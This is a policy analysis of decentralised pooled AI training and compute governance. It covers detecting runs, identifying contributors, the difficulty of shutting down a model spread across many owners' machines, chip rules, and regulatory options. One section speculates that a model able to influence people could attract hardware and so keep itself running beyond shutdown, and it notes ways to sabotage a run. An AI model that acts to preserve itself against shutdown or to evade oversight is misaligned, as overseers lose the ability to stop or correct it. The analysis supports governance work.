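Tools for finding datacentres don't work well on homes. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh of electricity a day, according to Ansari, while a gaming PC that draws 500 watts uses 12 kWh a day. Cloud companies' billing records show who rented which chips and for how long, but don't cover machines that people own. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but it needs the cooperation of whoever runs the cluster. Kryś and colleagues therefore have good reason to expect much weaker oversight if people can join a run without anyone's approval.

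Yet the main pooled runs so far have been easy to find because their operators advertised them. Pluralis Research's *Quick Start* explains how to install the software and join. An official with a suitable graphics card could have applied to join Pluralis-8B. While that model was training, a public dashboard showed its loss, its speed, and the number and locations of participating machines. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* also describes runs on its Psyche network as fully in the open and links to a dashboard.

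Outsiders could even estimate the training compute while the run was in progress. An early snapshot of the dashboard from Pluralis Research shows 122,000 tokens per second, which gives:

6 × 8.6 billion × 122,000 ≈ 6.3e15 FLOP/s

At that speed, the run would have taken six months to reach the EU's 1e23 criterion for general-purpose models and 50 years to reach 1e25. In the same snapshot, Pluralis's own machines accounted for 92% of the pool's rated computing power, a share that fell as contributors joined. OpenAI has disclosed much less about how it trained GPT-6 Astra.

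But these figures come from the operator, who could publish false ones or none. Pluralis also had no reason to hide a run so far below the thresholds, so its openness doesn't show what an operator would do if reporting were against its interests. A run that nobody announced wouldn't appear in any comparison of pooled runs.

A better reason to expect large pools of home computers to remain visible is that their operators must recruit contributors. Reaching 1e25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 20,000 cards, and an operator can hardly find that many contributors without the public noticing. A pool of datacentre servers needs far fewer participants, but existing monitoring tools cover that kind of hardware best. Recruitment would not expose a single developer that spreads out its own hardware to avoid oversight. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines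 this possibility and recommends countermeasures.

Authorities that know about a run may still want to know who is taking part. Agora's operator keeps a database of contributors' accounts and machines, and a monitoring program records when each machine was present. Avraham and colleagues added this program because a machine's entry in the network's shared directory expires soon after the machine leaves. A regulator could request these records from Pluralis.

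Other companies can identify some of the contributors too. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* says its runs combine home computers with machines from major cloud providers and small rental firms. Those providers and firms have billing records. The limit on network delay also keeps a run within one region. Pluralis tells contributors to choose machines in North America because its admission check routinely rejects those elsewhere. Only a few governments would therefore need to cooperate to reach most participants. This doesn't apply to every pool, since INTELLECT-1 was trained across continents.

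### Stopping a run

Long, who works at Pluralis, calls the difficulty of stopping a collectively trained model the "no-off problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his own approach. A few people can cut the power at a datacentre, but a model divided among many owners' machines keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. To stop it, the participants would have to agree to withdraw within a short time.

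If participants earn money when people use the model, they have an incentive to stay, and newcomers have an incentive to join. A model that could influence people might attract more hardware this way, and Long notes that it wouldn't need self-awareness to do so.

How hard it is to stop a dangerous run depends partly on how well the pool protects itself against saboteurs. If it checks only occasional contributions and makes cheats forfeit a deposit, an outsider willing to lose the money could repeatedly join and submit bad updates until the run failed. Long sees this as a possible way to stop a run in an emergency. If the pool could check everything almost perfectly and with little computation, this method would no longer work, and outsiders might have to disrupt the communication network physically.

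The problem is greatest when the same network also runs the finished model. Kryś and colleagues note that even when a developer publishes a model's weights, serving it to many users takes specialised hardware, usually in datacentres where authorities can intervene. If a network trained and ran the model on its members' machines, authorities might have no such place to intervene.

Long nevertheless argues that his approach would make AI safer overall. The training data and methods would be public, and many people would share decisions about the model. Nobody could extract the weights to remove the safeguards and distribute an altered copy. He also expects companies to race less because the pool would have more computing power than any of them.

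That last argument depends on pools overtaking the largest companies, which the device counts make unlikely. Public training data helps reviewers, but it doesn't reveal everything a model has learned from it, so Long goes too far in claiming that openness removes the whole risk of hidden harmful behaviour. Unextractable weights would protect the safeguards because no single party would have full control of the model, but that would also make the model hard to switch off.

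Pluralis-8B, however, had several off switches, because it depended on machines that the company controlled.

| What Pluralis controlled | If Pluralis had shut it down | If contributors had run it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Admission server | Nobody new could join, and existing certificates would expire | No central party could expel a machine or list everyone taking part |
| Reducers, which average the weights | Copies of each stage would drift apart | Averaging could continue without Pluralis, though less reliably |
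| First and last stages | Training would stop at once | Contributors would together hold the whole model |
| Trainers, which send samples through the pipeline | Workers would have nothing to process | Samples could keep moving without Pluralis |

One order to Pluralis could therefore have ended the run. The contributors couldn't have continued without Pluralis, because they held only the five middle stages.

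Some of this dependence was a choice. The code is public, and Avraham and colleagues explain that workers and trainers are enough to train a model, while the admission and monitoring services make it easier to coordinate strangers. Reducers may not need to be especially reliable either. In one test, the researchers switched off four of them during an exchange. That exchange was incomplete, but later ones worked normally.

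The company says it wants a protocol that needs no central orchestration. It has since moved closer to that goal with Pluralis-13B, a September 2026 test run in which machines passed samples directly to each other instead of through centralised trainers. Pluralis Research reports 62.4 billion training tokens, which implies about 5e21 FLOP if the model has 13 billion parameters. It mentions no change to how machines are admitted or how weights are averaged.

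Opening the first and last stages to contributors would make the biggest difference to enforcement, because the pool could then continue without the operator's copy of the model. Without central admission, an authority might have to contact participants one by one. But central admission is also the pool's main defence against bad work, so operators have a practical reason to keep it for now.

Even a run without a central machine has people who set it up. Nous Research says smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, coordinate its runs "with no human intermediary". Yet the same announcement describes the company choosing which model to train on the network. A regulator could hold such a company responsible, but a fine wouldn't stop the run if the company had no way to stop it.

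### Consumer cards and rules on chips

Agora can combine very different hardware in one run. According to Pluralis Research's overview of the system, a gaming card in someone's home may send its results to a datacentre chip in another region. A rule that covers only the datacentre chip would miss part of the run.

Thresholds on a model's total training compute apply to consumer hardware too, since an operation counts the same on any chip. Rules about sites don't cover home computers. Ansari explains that US export controls define restricted chips by performance, so they could cover a fast enough gaming card. But they restrict sales to certain countries and don't limit what owners elsewhere may compute.

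Limits on how fast chips can communicate would do even less. One proposal Ansari describes would restrict traffic outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. That is over 130 times the typical home upload speed, so the limit wouldn't slow a pool of home computers. Ansari also notes that no one has worked out which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing.

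A registry could in principle include consumer cards, because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. But manufacturers ship about 47 million graphics cards a year, mostly to people who will never train an AI model. The authorities would have to track all those cards through sales, repairs and resales to find the few used in a pool.

Missing these cards has little practical effect for now, because the first pool to cross the EU's 1e25 threshold will probably consist of datacentre servers, which rules on chips and sites can cover more easily.

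### What each response would catch

Regulators could oversee the people who run a pool, the hardware it uses or the model it produces.

| Response | Would catch | Would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on operators | Runs with a known operator, on any hardware | Runs with no operator or one beyond the law's reach | Administration for small projects and less privacy for contributors |
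| Memory or capacity limits for unregistered clusters | Undeclared groups of powerful chips | Individual home computers | Registration and inspection of more small sites |
| Chip tracking | Tracked chips in undeclared places | Chips without tracking and the purpose of the computation | Technical development and less privacy for owners |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden runs that an insider reports | Runs whose insiders stay silent or know too little | Low |
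| Rules on release and use | Models that someone publishes or offers as a service | Private copies | Safety tests and oversight of services |

Duties on operators fit today's pools best, and the EU, California and New York already rely on them. A stricter law could also require operators of large runs to keep participant records and have a working way to stop the run. Agora already has both, so Pluralis would have to do little more to comply. But such a law would prohibit large runs with no central control, which Pluralis eventually wants to make possible.

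Capacity limits are better suited to hidden groups of datacentre chips than to consumer cards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests limiting how much memory a cluster may have without being monitored. If that weren't enough, governments could lower the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, but Barnett acknowledges that this would make oversight harder and more intrusive. A limit strict enough to cover a single high-end gaming card would apply to an estimated 3.5 to 12 million cards, most of them used for games.

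Tracking a chip's location may be fairly cheap. The method Ansari describes measures how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers, which limits how far away it can be because a signal can't travel faster than light. Researchers he cites expect the method to need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. It would show where a chip is but not what it computes. Meters that count a chip's operations could help with that, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

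Barnett wants new AI chips to have location tracking that owners can't switch off. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent chips in the cloud instead. That would keep more hardware in places that governments can monitor. It would also make small developers more dependent on the large companies that pooled training is supposed to counterbalance.

Whistleblower protection costs little by comparison. Barnett recommends it for employees of AI developers, so a law would have to extend it to volunteers for it to help with pools. Volunteers may have less to report, though, because a contributor to Agora sees one stage of the model and might not know about other runs or the operator's plans for the result.

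Rules on release apply however a model was trained, but they have to take effect before copies spread. Barnett argues that controlling use is much harder than controlling training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips in a single cluster can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

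Kryś and colleagues are right that authorities could still act against companies that offer such a model on a large scale. Rules on use could therefore limit how many people have easy access to it, even if they couldn't prevent private use. These rules would be harder to apply to the kind of model Long proposes, because its owners would run it together and might never release the weights.

### How urgent the problem is

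How much detection matters depends on the government's goal. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of banning training above a set amount of compute. A single undetected run could defeat such a ban. But a reporting law is useful if most developers comply, and Barnett says comprehensive monitoring may not be directly relevant to rules based on liability or company reports.

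He recommends acting early because nobody knows how much untracked hardware, or how much progress in distributed training, would make a later ban unworkable. The regime he describes would also restrict research that advances distributed training. That would be a considerable drawback, since the same research helps companies keep ordinary datacentre runs going when chips fail.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call the fears overstated and think there is more time. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, even if they spread it over several sites. Governments can monitor so few companies by tracking chip purchases, and the construction of large sites and fibre links would be hard to hide.

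This reasoning is mainly about companies that link their own datacentres. The point about construction doesn't apply to a pool of home computers, which needs no new buildings or cables, but the point about scale does, because no pool has come close to frontier compute. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could change this, since it needs less communication than pretraining. That caution is reasonable, although a pool that only generates attempts still depends on someone else's pretrained model and on a cluster to update it.

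Epoch AI doesn't expect pools to catch up with the frontier this decade but thinks they may not trail far behind, which would limit how large a model governments can regulate through datacentres alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 409* (2025) that INTELLECT-2, if successful, would further change the number of potential players in the race to advanced AI. More developers would mean more organisations to oversee, even if none of them hid anything.

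Sceptics of compute thresholds raise the more basic objection that training compute is becoming a poorer measure of what a model can do. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 1e26 FLOP today would take 1e25 in about two years at the slow rate, or seven months at the fast one. Ansari notes that models can also improve by learning from other models or by using more compute when they answer. These changes would weaken the thresholds even if nobody trained over the internet, and they would also bring more capable models within reach of small pools.

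Long's objection is political. A few large countries develop most frontier models, so their governments set the rules for users elsewhere who had no say in them. This is an argument for giving more countries a say in those rules, and it would apply to datacentre models even if pools didn't exist.

Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. They expect hardware controls such as export restrictions to remain relevant, because low-communication training still needs as much computing power. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences. They propose judging such models by the risk they add to what already exists.

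By that standard, the pooled models trained so far add very little risk, since Covenant-72B is roughly comparable to a model Meta released in 2023. The added risk could be greater if a pool used reinforcement learning to improve one of the best openly available models, because the pool would start from a much more capable model and need far less compute of its own.
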